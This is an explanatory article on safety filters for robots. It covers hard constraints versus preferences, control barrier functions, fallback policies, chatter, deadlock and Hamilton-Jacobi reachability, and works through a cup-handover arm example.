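# Safety Filters for Robots: Certified Hard Constraints and Soft Preferences

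## What a safety filter protects, and what a preference asks for

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's ordinary controller and its motors. It checks each command and passes most on unchanged, but alters or replaces any that would lead to a failure the designer has ruled out in advance. Engineers have put such filters on drones, cars, walking robots and robot arms, partly because many of the controllers they would like to use, especially neural networks, come with no safety guarantee of their own.

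Engineers call the ordinary controller the nominal controller. It pursues the task, and the filter doesn't need to know how it works. As Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues note in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, it can be a control law designed by hand, a program that learned to maximise a reward, or a human operator. The word "certified", often applied to these filters, can mean either that a mathematical proof shows a safety property holds under stated assumptions, or that a product has been formally assessed against a safety standard. The definitions below use the first meaning.

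### State, command, disturbance, failure

Take a robot arm that carries a cup along a straight line towards a person. Two numbers describe the situation well enough to predict what comes next: the gap $p$ between the robot's hand and the person, in metres, and the speed $v$ at which the hand closes that gap. Together they form the state $x = (p, v)$. The command $u$ is whatever the controller can set afresh at each control cycle. Here it is the hand's acceleration, and the motors limit it to between −2 and 2 m/s². The disturbance $d$ stands for everything the model cannot predict. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), whose review *The Safety Filter* supplies most of the vocabulary, count wind, motor wear and plain modelling error under this heading. A person who leans forward would count too. A model $f$ of the robot and its surroundings turns the three quantities into the next state:

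$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k).$$

The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states that the robot must never enter. For a car it might hold every position off the highway, and for a robotic prosthesis every posture that forces the user's joint past its range. For the arm it holds every state with $p < 0$, in which the hand has pushed into the person. (Coming to rest at exactly $p = 0$ counts as a narrow escape. A designer who wants some clearance subtracts a minimum distance first.) It helps to have a margin function $g(x)$, a number that is negative exactly in the failure set; for the arm, $g(x) = p$ will do. The safety requirement is then

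$$x_k \notin \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for all } k \geq 0.$$

The requirement is difficult mainly because it must hold at every time step. A robot works for hours but plans at most a few seconds ahead, so it cannot check each one in turn.

### Not yet in collision is not the same as safe

Suppose the hand approaches at 1 m/s. Braking as hard as the motors allow, it needs half a second to stop, and in that time it covers

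$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.25 \text{ m}.$$

If the person is only 0.2 m away, a collision is already certain, even though the hand hasn't touched anyone yet. Under full braking, the hand still hits the person about 0.28 seconds later at roughly 0.45 m/s, and any weaker braking makes the impact harder. To avoid the collision, the robot had to start braking at least 5 cm earlier.

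The same gap of 0.2 m is harmless at lower speeds, because the hand can stop within it from up to about 0.89 m/s. So distance alone doesn't determine whether the arm is safe, and a filter that waited until no margin was left would act too late. Wabersich and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may have reached a state from which no steering can keep it there.

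What the filter has to protect, then, is a smaller region than "everything outside the failure set". For the arm, the region is

$$\Omega^* = \{(p, v) : p \geq 0 \text{ and, if } v > 0,\ p \geq v^2/4\},$$

the states in which the gap is at least as long as the stopping distance. From any state in this region the arm can stay in it. Under full braking the gap shrinks at the rate $v$, and the stopping distance $v^2/4$ shrinks at exactly the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant until the hand stops. After that, a command of zero keeps it where it is.

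Control theorists call this property controlled invariance. A set $\Omega$ has it if some policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns a command to each state, keeps the system inside:

$$f(x, \pi(x), d) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ and every } d \in \mathcal{D},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of disturbances that the designer has decided to allow for. A safe set is a controlled-invariant set that shares no state with the failure set. This gets rid of the infinite list of checks. If the robot is in the set now, and the filter refuses every command that could take it out in the next step, the robot never fails.

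Which gaps count as safe depends on the range $\mathcal{D}$. If worn motors might deliver only 1.6 m/s² of braking, the arm at 1 m/s may need 0.31 m to stop, so a gap of 0.28 m no longer counts as safe.

Finding some safe set is easy. In a room where nothing else moves, all collision-free positions at rest form one, and the robot stays in it by never moving. Hsu and colleagues note that such a robot may not satisfy some customers. It lacks what computer scientists call "liveness". Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety for computer programs in 1977, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains the two terms intuitively: safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A useful filter leaves room for liveness, which is why researchers are interested in the maximal safe set, the set of every state from which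 some policy could keep the robot safe. The region $\Omega^*$ above is the maximal safe set for the arm with perfect brakes, since from any state outside it even the hardest braking ends in contact.

These definitions draw on two older lines of work. At the RAND Corporation, which he joined in 1948, the mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed a theory of pursuit games, in which one player tries to catch another. The theory stayed in internal RAND papers until Isaacs published the book *Differential Games* in 1965, as Breitner (2005) recounts in *The Genesis of Differential Games in Light of Isaacs' Contributions*. Safety analysis uses the same game, with the robot's controller as the evader and the worst possible disturbance as the pursuer. Barrier functions go back to a 1942 paper by Mitio Nagumo, which gives conditions for the solutions of a differential equation to stay in a given set. Menner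 and Lavretsky (2024) translated it into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. If the set consists of the states where some smooth function $h$ is at least zero, then, roughly, $h$ must not be decreasing at the edge. Ames and colleagues trace the idea through the "barrier certificates" of the 2000s to control barrier functions, which apply it to systems that a controller steers.

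### A line and a ranking

The instructions "Do not hit the person" and "hand over the cup gently" differ in logical form, not just in urgency.

A safety filter enforces a hard constraint, which divides states into allowed and forbidden. If the constraint is that a robot's hand must not touch a person, a hand that stops 1 cm away satisfies it as fully as one that stops 50 cm away. Every run must satisfy the constraint, so safe runs cannot offset a failure. Much research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, instead limits the *expected* cost of failures. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that such a limit still permits a rare catastrophe on an individual run. They require that the probability of never entering the failure set equal one.

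"Gently" is a preference. Philosophers treat a preference as a comparative evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It takes two alternatives to state one. The formal logic of preference, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, builds on two relations, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains: "better than", written $\succ$, and "equal in value to", written $\sim$. For the arm, the alternatives are whole movements. Suppose the hand can be travelling at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 m/s when the person takes hold of the cup, and suppose this person cares only about that speed. Then

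$$\text{handover at } 0.1 \succ \text{handover at } 0.3 \succ \text{handover at } 0.5,$$

and that is the whole content of the preference. Nothing in it marks 0.5 m/s as forbidden. If an obstacle rules out the slowest movement, the ranking still picks the best of what remains, whereas a constraint that no available movement satisfies offers no guidance about which to choose. A preference also belongs to somebody. A nurse in a hurry and a patient with a tremor may rank the same three handovers in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

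A designer can turn the ranking into a hard constraint by defining gentle as below 0.3 m/s. The filter can then enforce it, but the threshold is the designer's choice, and it treats 0.29 m/s and 0.05 m/s as equally good and 0.31 m/s as a failure. Isaacs studied the relation between these two forms in pursuit games. Hsu and colleagues explain that he separated "games of kind", which somebody wins, from "games of degree", which the players play for a score, and showed that every game of kind can be represented as a game of degree. Whether the pursuer catches the evader becomes a contest over how close the two ever come. Turning that score back into a winner requires a capture radius, the distance at which the evader counts as caught. A pursuit game usually specifies this radius, but there may be no corresponding number for gentleness.

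A soft constraint is an intermediate form that sets a limit but lets the robot exceed it for a penalty, with a slack variable measuring by how much. The difference between hard constraints and preferences remains, and someone still has to choose the limit, as well as the penalty.

### Why designers keep safety and the task apart

The designer must find the policy that performs best among those that never fail. Performance is measured by a score, which Hsu and colleagues say usually includes completion time, energy use, and the user's comfort and satisfaction. Gentleness is therefore normally part of the score. Optimizing performance and guaranteeing safety at the same time is hard, and the designer would have to do it again for every new task. The alternative is to build one safety filter that works for any task, and use it with any number of task controllers that don't have to account for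 safety.

It is not obvious that this costs nothing, since a controller that somebody else keeps correcting might do worse than one that took safety into account from the start. Hsu and colleagues show that in the ideal case the cost is zero. For each state $x$, let $U^s(x)$ be the set of commands that keep the next state inside the maximal safe set whatever the disturbance does. A perfect filter $\phi$ meets two conditions wherever $U^s(x)$ is not empty:

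$$\phi(x, u) \in U^s(x) \text{ for every command } u, \qquad \phi(x, u) = u \text{ whenever } u \in U^s(x).$$

The filter always returns a safe command, and it changes only commands that could take the robot directly out of the largest safe set. The best score that any controller can reach behind such a filter equals the best score that any safe policy can reach. Every controller behind the filter behaves safely, so none can beat the best safe policy. The best safe policy issues only commands in $U^s(x)$, which the filter passes unchanged, so it reaches the same score behind the filter.

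The arm's control cycle is a hundredth of a second. When the hand is moving at 1 m/s with a gap of 0.26 m, the perfect filter allows a command to keep going, because the next state has a gap of 0.25 m, which is just enough for the hand to stop. One cycle later, the same command would leave only 0.24 m, so the filter replaces it with full braking. The hand comes to rest against the person's fingers without ever leaving the safe set.

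Relying on the safety filter to stop the arm is a bad way to hand someone a cup. The arm approaches at full speed, then brakes as hard as it can for half a second, which spills the coffee even though the constraint holds throughout. For a gentle handover, the nominal controller has to slow the arm long before the filter would intervene.

Oh and colleagues applied the separation to learning. They treat the filter as part of the environment in which the program learns. They prove that if a policy comes within any given distance of the best possible return in that filtered environment, then the same policy, used with the same filter, comes equally close to the best safe policy in the original environment. They also ran simulations with a small wheeled robot on two tasks. One filter used simulation to check whether the robot could still come to a stop after each command. With this filter, there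 were no violations in any of the five training runs per task, and the resulting policies scored as well as or better than policies trained without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of which states are safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which nobody can compute for most robots of practical interest. It also assumes that the program learned with the filter in place. Many robots now break that second assumption because they run large general-purpose models that learned from human demonstrations in which no filter intervened. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect on a real arm with two such models and two jobs, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, both with an obstacle in the direct path. Without a filter, the arm hit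 the obstacle in every run. With a filter, it never did, but one model finished only 5% of its runs and the other 40%. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the models often failed from there. When the team recorded more varied ways of doing each job, without increasing the number of demonstrations, success with the filter rose to between 65% and 90%.

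Training on the varied demonstrations fixes only the task side. With the filter off, one of the models trained this way avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles, and in 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones. The filter was therefore still needed for safety, and the task controller had to be ready for its corrections. Earlier work had found a milder form of this problem, in which a controller that does not account for the filter repeatedly issues the same unsafe command, and the robot jerks back and forth between that command and the filter's correction.

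The separation has another limit, which matters more once preferences are involved. Although a filter is independent of the task, it depends on the failure set. Oh and colleagues can reuse one filter for any number of tasks only as long as the robot's dynamics and the forbidden states stay the same, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that changing the failure set typically means redesigning or retraining the filter. The old filter still works if a cup replaces the sponge, but it no longer protects the right set if a cup of boiling tea must stay 10 cm further from the person's face.

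## How the filter changes a command

In each control cycle, a robot's software reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors, which hold it until the next cycle. The filter acts just before the software sends the command.

### One control cycle

Hsu and colleagues divide the filter into three parts. A monitor tests the proposed command, and an intervention scheme determines what the motors receive. Both rely on a fallback policy, a safety-seeking behaviour such as braking.

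To test a command, the monitor has to predict its effect. Some monitors simulate the robot carrying out one cycle of the proposed command and then the fallback policy, and they approve the command if the simulated robot comes to rest without entering the failure set. For the arm, they simulate a hundredth of a second of the proposed motion followed by full braking. Other monitors evaluate a function that already encodes which states are safe, so each cycle needs only a little arithmetic.

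Either way, the filter checks whether the fallback policy would still work after the command. If it would not, the filter can start braking now, so the arm never leaves the safe set of states from which braking works. Hsu and colleagues prove this more generally for any nominal controller, provided that the fallback policy passes the check at the start. The fallback policy must always be available, even if the robot never uses it.

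The filter must finish its computation within one control cycle. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) ran a filter on an electric motor drive that takes a new command every 150 microseconds. The slowest computation took 28 microseconds. Larger robots allow more time. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that took 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds on average and 22.2 milliseconds at worst. In each of 12 trials, a human operator steering the robot remotely first operated the correct switch and then deliberately approached a wrong one, which the robot never operated. The filter changed 8.45% of the commands it could act on in one arrangement of the switches and 26.78% in another. These percentages depend partly on how long the tool stays near the limit, so they don't measure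 how hard the task is.

### Replacing a command or adjusting it

The simplest intervention is a switch. If $u$ is the proposed command and $\pi_b$ the fallback policy, the filter sends

$$\phi(x,u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u \text{ passes the test,} \\ \pi_b(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Switching to a fallback policy requires only that policy and a test, and it leaves the nominal controller's commands unchanged until one fails the test. But the replacement command doesn't depend on what the nominal controller proposed. If the controller proposes moving the hand at 0.5 m/s where 0.3 m/s would be safe, the filter brakes instead of slowing the hand to 0.3 m/s. Alternatively, the filter can search all the commands that pass the test for the one nearest to the proposal, which here is 0.3 m/s.

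Wabersich and colleagues compared several filters on a simulated pendulum that a motor at its base holds upright. Every filter kept the pendulum within the required 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of vertical while a deliberately bad controller pushed with full torque for six seconds, changing direction every two seconds. With a simple switching filter, the torque jumped rapidly back and forth near the edge of the safe set. A filter that chose the permitted torque nearest to the controller's gave a smooth signal, with jumps only where the controller itself jumped, but its safe set excluded some states that the pendulum could have visited safely. A predictive filter, which plans a backup trajectory 20 steps ahead in every cycle, was smooth and permissive but needed several orders of magnitude more computation.

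A filter that makes the smallest possible change at each moment can still interfere more than necessary overall. For comparison, Wabersich and colleagues also computed an ideal filter that was given every future command in advance. It overrode the controller for the first 1.8 seconds, and after that it could pass every command unchanged. A real filter cannot plan this way because it has no access to the controller's future commands.

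People notice how a filter intervenes. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) studied 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One filter took over completely at the last possible moment. Another began earlier and kept the steering and pedal commands as close as it could to the driver's own. Drivers with the gradual filter felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied than those with the last-moment filter, and were at least as safe. Compared with driving without a filter, the gradual filter also improved safety and satisfaction without reducing comfort or sense of control.

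### The barrier condition

A filter that picks the nearest permitted command needs a rule for which commands are permitted. Control barrier functions supply a widely used one.

Suppose that the arm now takes a speed as its command, and built-in motor controllers produce that speed. The designer wants the hand to stay at least 0.2 m from the person, who reaches across the remaining distance to take the cup. With $p$ for the gap, as before, let

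$$h = p - 0.2,$$

which is non-negative exactly where the arm respects the limit. If the person stands still and the hand approaches at speed $v$, then $h$ changes at the rate $\dot h = -v$.

The filter has to limit how fast $h$ may fall. As Ames and colleagues recount, earlier definitions in effect required $\dot h \geq 0$ everywhere. That is safe, but the gap could then never shrink and the cup would never arrive. Nagumo's theorem requires $\dot h \geq 0$ only at the edge, where $h = 0$, so a filter built on it alone can wait until the hand is there and then stop it dead. The modern condition lies between the two:

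$$\dot h \geq -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. As it shrinks, so does the permitted rate of decrease, which reaches zero at the edge. (In the general theory, any increasing function of $h$ that passes through zero can take the place of $\alpha h$.)

The proof that $h$ stays non-negative takes one line. Multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot h + \alpha h\right) \geq 0.$$

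The product $e^{\alpha t}h$ therefore never decreases, which gives $h(t) \geq h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero but never falls below it, so a hand that starts at least 0.2 m away stays at least 0.2 m away.

The same inequality helps the robot recover after a violation. If the person leans forward until the gap is 0.15 m, then $h = -0.05$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the condition requires $h$ to rise at 0.1 m/s or faster, so the hand has to back away.

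### From the condition to a command

For many robots the state changes according to $\dot x = f_0(x) + B(x)u$. Here $f_0$ describes the motion under a zero command, and $B$ describes how strongly each part of the command acts on the state. The nearest permitted command is then the solution of

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f_0(x) + B(x)u\big) \geq -\alpha h(x),$$

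where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal controller's proposal and $\nabla h$ is the gradient, the direction in which $h$ grows fastest. Mathematicians call such a problem a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under linear inequalities. Solvers handle these quickly. If the command enters the dynamics in a more complicated way, the problem is no longer convex and, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out, it becomes difficult to guarantee that the solver will finish in time.

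With a single inequality and no limits on the command, the filter needs no solver. Let $b = B^\top \nabla h$, which measures how strongly each part of the command raises $\dot h$, and let

$$\eta = \nabla h\cdot(f_0 + B u_{\text{nom}}) + \alpha h.$$

If $\eta$ is positive or zero, the proposal satisfies the condition. If it is negative, its size is the shortfall. The permitted commands fill one side of a plane perpendicular to $b$, so the shortest way to reach them is to move along $b$. A step of $k$ times $b$ raises $\dot h$ by $k\lVert b\rVert^2$, and making up the shortfall takes $k = -\eta/\lVert b\rVert^2$. Hence

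$$u^* = \begin{cases} u_{\text{nom}} & \text{if } \eta \geq 0, \\[2pt] u_{\text{nom}} - \dfrac{\eta}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\, b & \text{if } \eta < 0. \end{cases}$$

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version that weights changes to some parts of the command more heavily than others. For the arm, $b = -1$, because each extra metre per second of approach lowers $\dot h$ by one metre per second. At a gap of 0.3 m, with $\alpha = 2$ per second and a proposal of 0.5 m/s, $\eta = -0.5 + 2 \times 0.1 = -0.3$, so the filter sends $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ m/s.

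With motor limits and further constraints, the filter needs a solver again, and there may be no command that satisfies them all. Designers therefore often let the solver relax the barrier condition at a high penalty. For robot arms, *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that this works in most cases but no longer guarantees safety.

### How early to slow down

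For the arm, the barrier condition amounts to a speed limit that depends on the gap:

$$v \leq \alpha\,(p - 0.2).$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a nominal speed of 0.5 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the gap shrinks to 0.45 m, where the cap equals 0.5 m/s. The cap then sets the speed, which falls to 0.2 m/s at a gap of 0.3 m and 0.02 m/s at 0.21 m. The hand approaches the 0.2 m line but never reaches it.

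While the hand follows the cap, $v = \alpha h$, so its speed changes at the rate $\alpha \dot h = -\alpha v$. The deceleration is greatest, at $0.5\alpha$, when the hand first reaches the cap and is still moving at 0.5 m/s.

| $\alpha$ (per second) | Gap at which slowing begins | Greatest deceleration | Time from a gap of 0.45 m to 0.21 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 m | 1 m/s² | 1.6 s |
| 4 | 0.325 m | 2 m/s² | 0.9 s |
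| 10 | 0.25 m | 5 m/s² | 0.6 s |

An arm whose motors can brake at no more than 2 m/s² therefore needs $\alpha \leq 4$ per second at a nominal speed of 0.5 m/s, and $\alpha \leq 2$ per second at 1 m/s. The proof does not account for this braking limit, because in its model the hand reaches any commanded speed at once. With $\alpha = 10$, a real arm moving at 0.5 m/s would begin to brake 5 cm before the line but need 6.25 cm to stop, so the hand would end up more than a centimetre inside the protected zone.

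The length of the control cycle, $\Delta t$, sets a much higher ceiling on $\alpha$. The hand keeps its speed between updates, so $h$ can fall by $\alpha h\,\Delta t$ in one cycle, and $h$ stays non-negative only if $\alpha \leq 1/\Delta t$. For the arm, this limit is 100 per second, 25 times what the motors can follow. At this ceiling, the hand may use up its remaining margin in a single cycle, and the filter intervenes only at the edge. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues treat the choice between early and late intervention as a single tuning parameter, and recommend early intervention for robots with slow actuators or noisy sensors.

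The proof covers every row of the table, as long as the hand can follow the commanded speed. A steady deceleration of 1 m/s² tilts the surface of the coffee by about 6 degrees, and one of 5 m/s² tilts it by about 27 degrees. The inequality does not distinguish between the two, so a designer who wants a smooth approach has to consider deceleration when choosing $\alpha$.

### When the command is a force

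Many robots take forces or accelerations as commands, which cannot change the hand's speed instantly. Since $\dot h = -v$ depends only on the present speed, the condition $\dot h \geq -\alpha h$ no longer contains the command, and the filter cannot directly enforce it by changing the command. The command appears only when $h$ is differentiated a second time. If the command $u$ is the hand's acceleration, then $\ddot h = -u$. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the relative degree as the number of differentiations needed for the command to appear. For a limit on an arm's position, the relative degree is one if the arm takes speed commands and two if it takes torque commands.

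One solution is to apply the barrier condition twice. Define a second quantity, $\nu = \dot h + \alpha_1 h$. If $\nu$ never falls below zero, neither does $h$, by the proof above. The filter can keep $\nu$ non-negative by enforcing $\dot\nu \geq -\alpha_2 \nu$, which works out as

$$\ddot h + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\dot h + \alpha_1\alpha_2\, h \geq 0.$$

For the arm, this becomes a limit on acceleration:

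$$u \leq \alpha_1\alpha_2\,(p - 0.2) - (\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,v.$$

Ames and colleagues call functions of this kind exponential control barrier functions. Suppose both constants are 4 per second and the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s. The filter then starts to slow the hand at a gap of 0.45 m, the same gap at which the speed cap with $\alpha = 2$ took effect. The deceleration builds up from zero to a peak of 0.74 m/s² a quarter of a second later, whereas the speed cap imposed 1 m/s² at once. The hand also gets within a centimetre of the line sooner, after 1.1 seconds instead of 1.6.

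The guarantee now holds only if both $h$ and $\nu$ are non-negative at the start, as *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) stresses. If someone turns the filter on when the hand is 0.3 m away and moving at 0.5 m/s, then $\nu = -0.5 + 4 \times 0.1 = -0.1$, and the theorem does not apply. The formula requires 2.4 m/s² of braking, which is more than the motors can deliver. Yet full braking at 2 m/s² would stop the hand in 6.25 cm, and it has 10 cm. A barrier function that includes the stopping distance, $h = p - 0.2 - v^2/4$ for an approaching hand, avoids this problem. Its first derivative already contains the acceleration, and full braking always satisfies the condition. Such a function is much harder to find for a robot with many joints.

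A designer can also keep speed as the command and rely on the motors to follow it quickly. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) proves that a barrier function designed for a simplified model carries over to the full robot under two main conditions. The parts the model leaves out must settle fast enough, and the filter must enforce $\dot h \geq -\alpha h$ with some margin. The faster those parts settle, the larger the region the proof covers. Simulations of two robot arms agreed with the theory.

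### Chatter

A switching filter can make a robot shake. Suppose the arm again takes speed commands, the nominal controller keeps commanding an advance at 0.5 m/s, and the fallback policy backs away at the same speed. When the hand is 4 mm outside the line, the next advance of 5 mm would cross it, so the filter switches to the fallback. One cycle later the hand is 9 mm outside, the advance passes the test, and the hand returns to 4 mm. The filter's output changes direction a hundred times a second until the controller stops commanding an advance.

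Engineers call this chatter. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists worn gearboxes, heat and vibration in the robot's structure among the consequences. Fallback policies optimised purely for safety are especially prone to it, because they tend to run the motors at full power in one direction or the other. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, therefore compute the whole set of safe commands at each state, not just the safest one. Their three filters move the nominal command into this set, each with a different compromise between smoothness, performance and computing time.

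A cruder remedy for chatter is to keep the fallback policy running for a minimum time once it starts. This also removes the mathematical problem of an ideal switch flipping infinitely often in a finite time. But according to Wabersich and colleagues, the chatter can persist if the minimum time is short, and the robot may rarely carry out the nominal controller's commands if it is long.

The barrier condition prevents chatter in the arm because the permitted speed falls almost to zero before the hand reaches the line, but it doesn't prevent chatter in every robot. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* notes that near the edge, small fluctuations in the state can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. In the simulations of *The Space-Time Transform*, where the command was jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), standard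 barrier filters chattered severely. A barrier function with a memory of past states reduced the chatter by more than 99%, and every run stayed safe. A rival method that did the smoothing outside the barrier condition eliminated chatter, but none of its runs were safe, because the command no longer appeared in the inequality and the filter could not influence the robot.

Sometimes the nominal controller keeps proposing unsafe commands after the filter corrects them. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a humanoid whose controller follows a reaching movement that passes through an obstacle. The filter keeps the hand out, which leaves a tracking error, and the controller responds to the error by reaching forward again. Training the controller with the filter in place isn't enough to stop this, because a slightly unsafe proposal and a very unsafe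 one can lead to the same filtered command and the same reward. The training therefore has to penalise the filter's correction. Even that can fail if the filter can relax its constraint, since a worse proposal may then lead to more relaxation rather than a larger correction.

### Deadlock

A filtered robot can also be safe but stuck. Suppose the arm can also move sideways, and the cup belongs on a table directly behind the person. The nominal controller heads straight for the table. Near the person, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, so it reduces only the part of the velocity that points at the person. On a head-on approach, all of the velocity points at the person, so the hand slows down and comes to rest 20 cm away, even though there is free space to the left and right.

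A different $\alpha$ wouldn't help. When the robot is at rest, $\dot h = 0$. When the filter intervenes, it applies the smallest sufficient correction, so the barrier condition holds with equality and $\dot h = -\alpha h$. Both can be true only if $h = 0$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Mestres and colleagues prove that these unwanted resting points always lie on the edge of the safe set, where the nominal motion pushes straight against it, and that choosing another barrier function for the same set doesn't move them. They also show that if the robot moves in a plane around a bounded obstacle, and its nominal controller would otherwise reach the goal from anywhere, the number of these points is odd, so there is always at least one.

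Whether the robot gets stuck in practice depends on the shape of the obstacle. If the obstacle is round, a hand slightly left of centre keeps some leftward velocity and slides around it, so only an exactly head-on approach fails. If it is a wide, flat board, the nominal command pulls the hand back towards the middle, and the hand gets stuck from many starting positions. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that a related design, which combines the goal and the barrier condition in one quadratic program, can have resting points that attract the robot, even with simple linear dynamics and a single convex obstacle. The paper proposes an extended program that avoids resting points on the edge of the safe set.

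Two other remedies are less convincing. One changes the safety constraint when the robot gets stuck. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) warns that the robot may then leave the safe set if it is stuck on the set's edge, and Mestres and colleagues' result shows that a plain barrier filter gets stuck only there. The other remedy, described in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025), uses neural networks to predict how long a deadlock will last and adjusts $\alpha$ as the robot moves. This may steer the robot away from a resting point, but it cannot remove one in the setting that Mestres and colleagues analyse.

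*BIG-CBF* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the filter as it is and changes the commands it receives. Its wheeled robot has six behaviours: heading for the goal, passing an obstacle on the left or right, sidestepping to the left or right, and waiting. A slow planning layer simulates each behaviour over a short horizon and scores it for progress, smoothness and the amount of correction it would need from the filter, with penalties for standing still and for switching behaviour. The planner keeps to its choice for a minimum time so that the robot doesn't keep switching between left and right. In a benchmark of 3,600 simulated episodes, which also included rival methods, the system completed 99.78% of its tasks, and a physical robot finished all 15 of its runs without touching anything. The barrier filter still checks every command at the full control rate, so the safety constraint stays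 in force even if the planner picks the wrong side and the robot loses time.

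## How the safe set is found

A filter enforces whatever safe set its designer supplies. If the set leaves out safe states, the robot slows down or stops unnecessarily. If the set includes states from which a collision is certain, the filter lets through commands that lead to them, and the proofs of the previous section no longer apply.

For the arm, the stopping distance gives the exact set. Most robots have no such formula, and a plausible construction can include unsafe states. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) consider a car that must stay on a race track. They start from the car's distance to the edge of the track and apply the barrier condition twice, as in the previous section's example of an arm with acceleration commands. The resulting set contains many states from which the car cannot stay on the track, because the construction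 does not account for the limits on how hard the car can brake and turn.

Engineers have three main ways to find a set that respects such limits. They can compute it in advance for every state, check during operation whether the robot still has a safe way out, or train a neural network to estimate it.

### Computing the worst margin from every state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safety value function $V(x)$, the worst margin the robot will ever meet from state $x$ if it does its best to stay safe. (The name comes from the differential equation that replaces the recursion below when time is continuous.) The function satisfies

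$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

In the formula, $f(x,u,d)$ is the next state, and $V$ of that state is the worst margin from then on. The minimum over $d$ takes the least favourable disturbance in the allowed range, and the maximum over $u$ selects the command with the largest worst-case margin. Because the maximum is outside the minimum over $d$, the robot has to commit to a command before the disturbance is fixed. The term $g(x)$ is the margin now. The worst margin of the whole run occurs either now or later, so the outer minimum takes the smaller of $g(x)$ and the worst later margin.

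Since $V$ appears on both sides, engineers solve the equation by working backwards. They start with $V = g$ at the end of a short horizon, then apply the right-hand side repeatedly, extending the horizon by one control cycle each time. In the first section's example, the arm has a gap of 0.2 m and a speed of 1 m/s, and a collision is already certain. With a horizon of 0.1 seconds, the worst margin under full braking is 0.11 m, so the arm appears safe. The margin turns negative once the horizon extends past the moment of impact. It reaches −0.05 m at half a second, when the hand has stopped, and stays there for longer horizons.

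For the arm without disturbances, the final answer has a formula. Let $a$ be the strongest braking the motors can deliver. The best the hand can do is brake at full strength, and the gap is smallest when the hand stops, which suggests

$$V(p,v) = p - \frac{v^2}{2a} \quad \text{for } v > 0.$$

To check this against the recursion, apply an acceleration $u$ between $-a$ and $a$ for one cycle of length $\Delta t$. The hand covers a distance $s = v\Delta t + \tfrac12 u\,\Delta t^2$, and its squared speed becomes $v^2 + 2us$. The value at the next state is therefore

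$$(p - s) - \frac{v^2 + 2us}{2a} = p - \frac{v^2}{2a} - \Big(1 + \frac{u}{a}\Big)s.$$

Each cycle costs the arm $(1 + u/a)s$ of its value. That is zero under full braking, $s$ at constant speed and $2s$ under full acceleration. The maximum over commands is therefore at $u = -a$, where the value stays at $p - v^2/(2a)$. This is less than the present margin $p$, so the outer minimum leaves it unchanged, and the two sides agree. (In the last cycle the hand stops partway through, which shifts the result by less than a tenth of a millimetre.)

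With $a = 2$ m/s², the states where $V \geq 0$ are exactly the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$ from the first section. Subtracting a minimum distance of 0.2 m gives $p - 0.2 - v^2/4$, the barrier function recommended for this arm in the previous section. Hsu and colleagues note that, in general, the value function is a valid control barrier function for the largest possible safe set wherever it is smooth.

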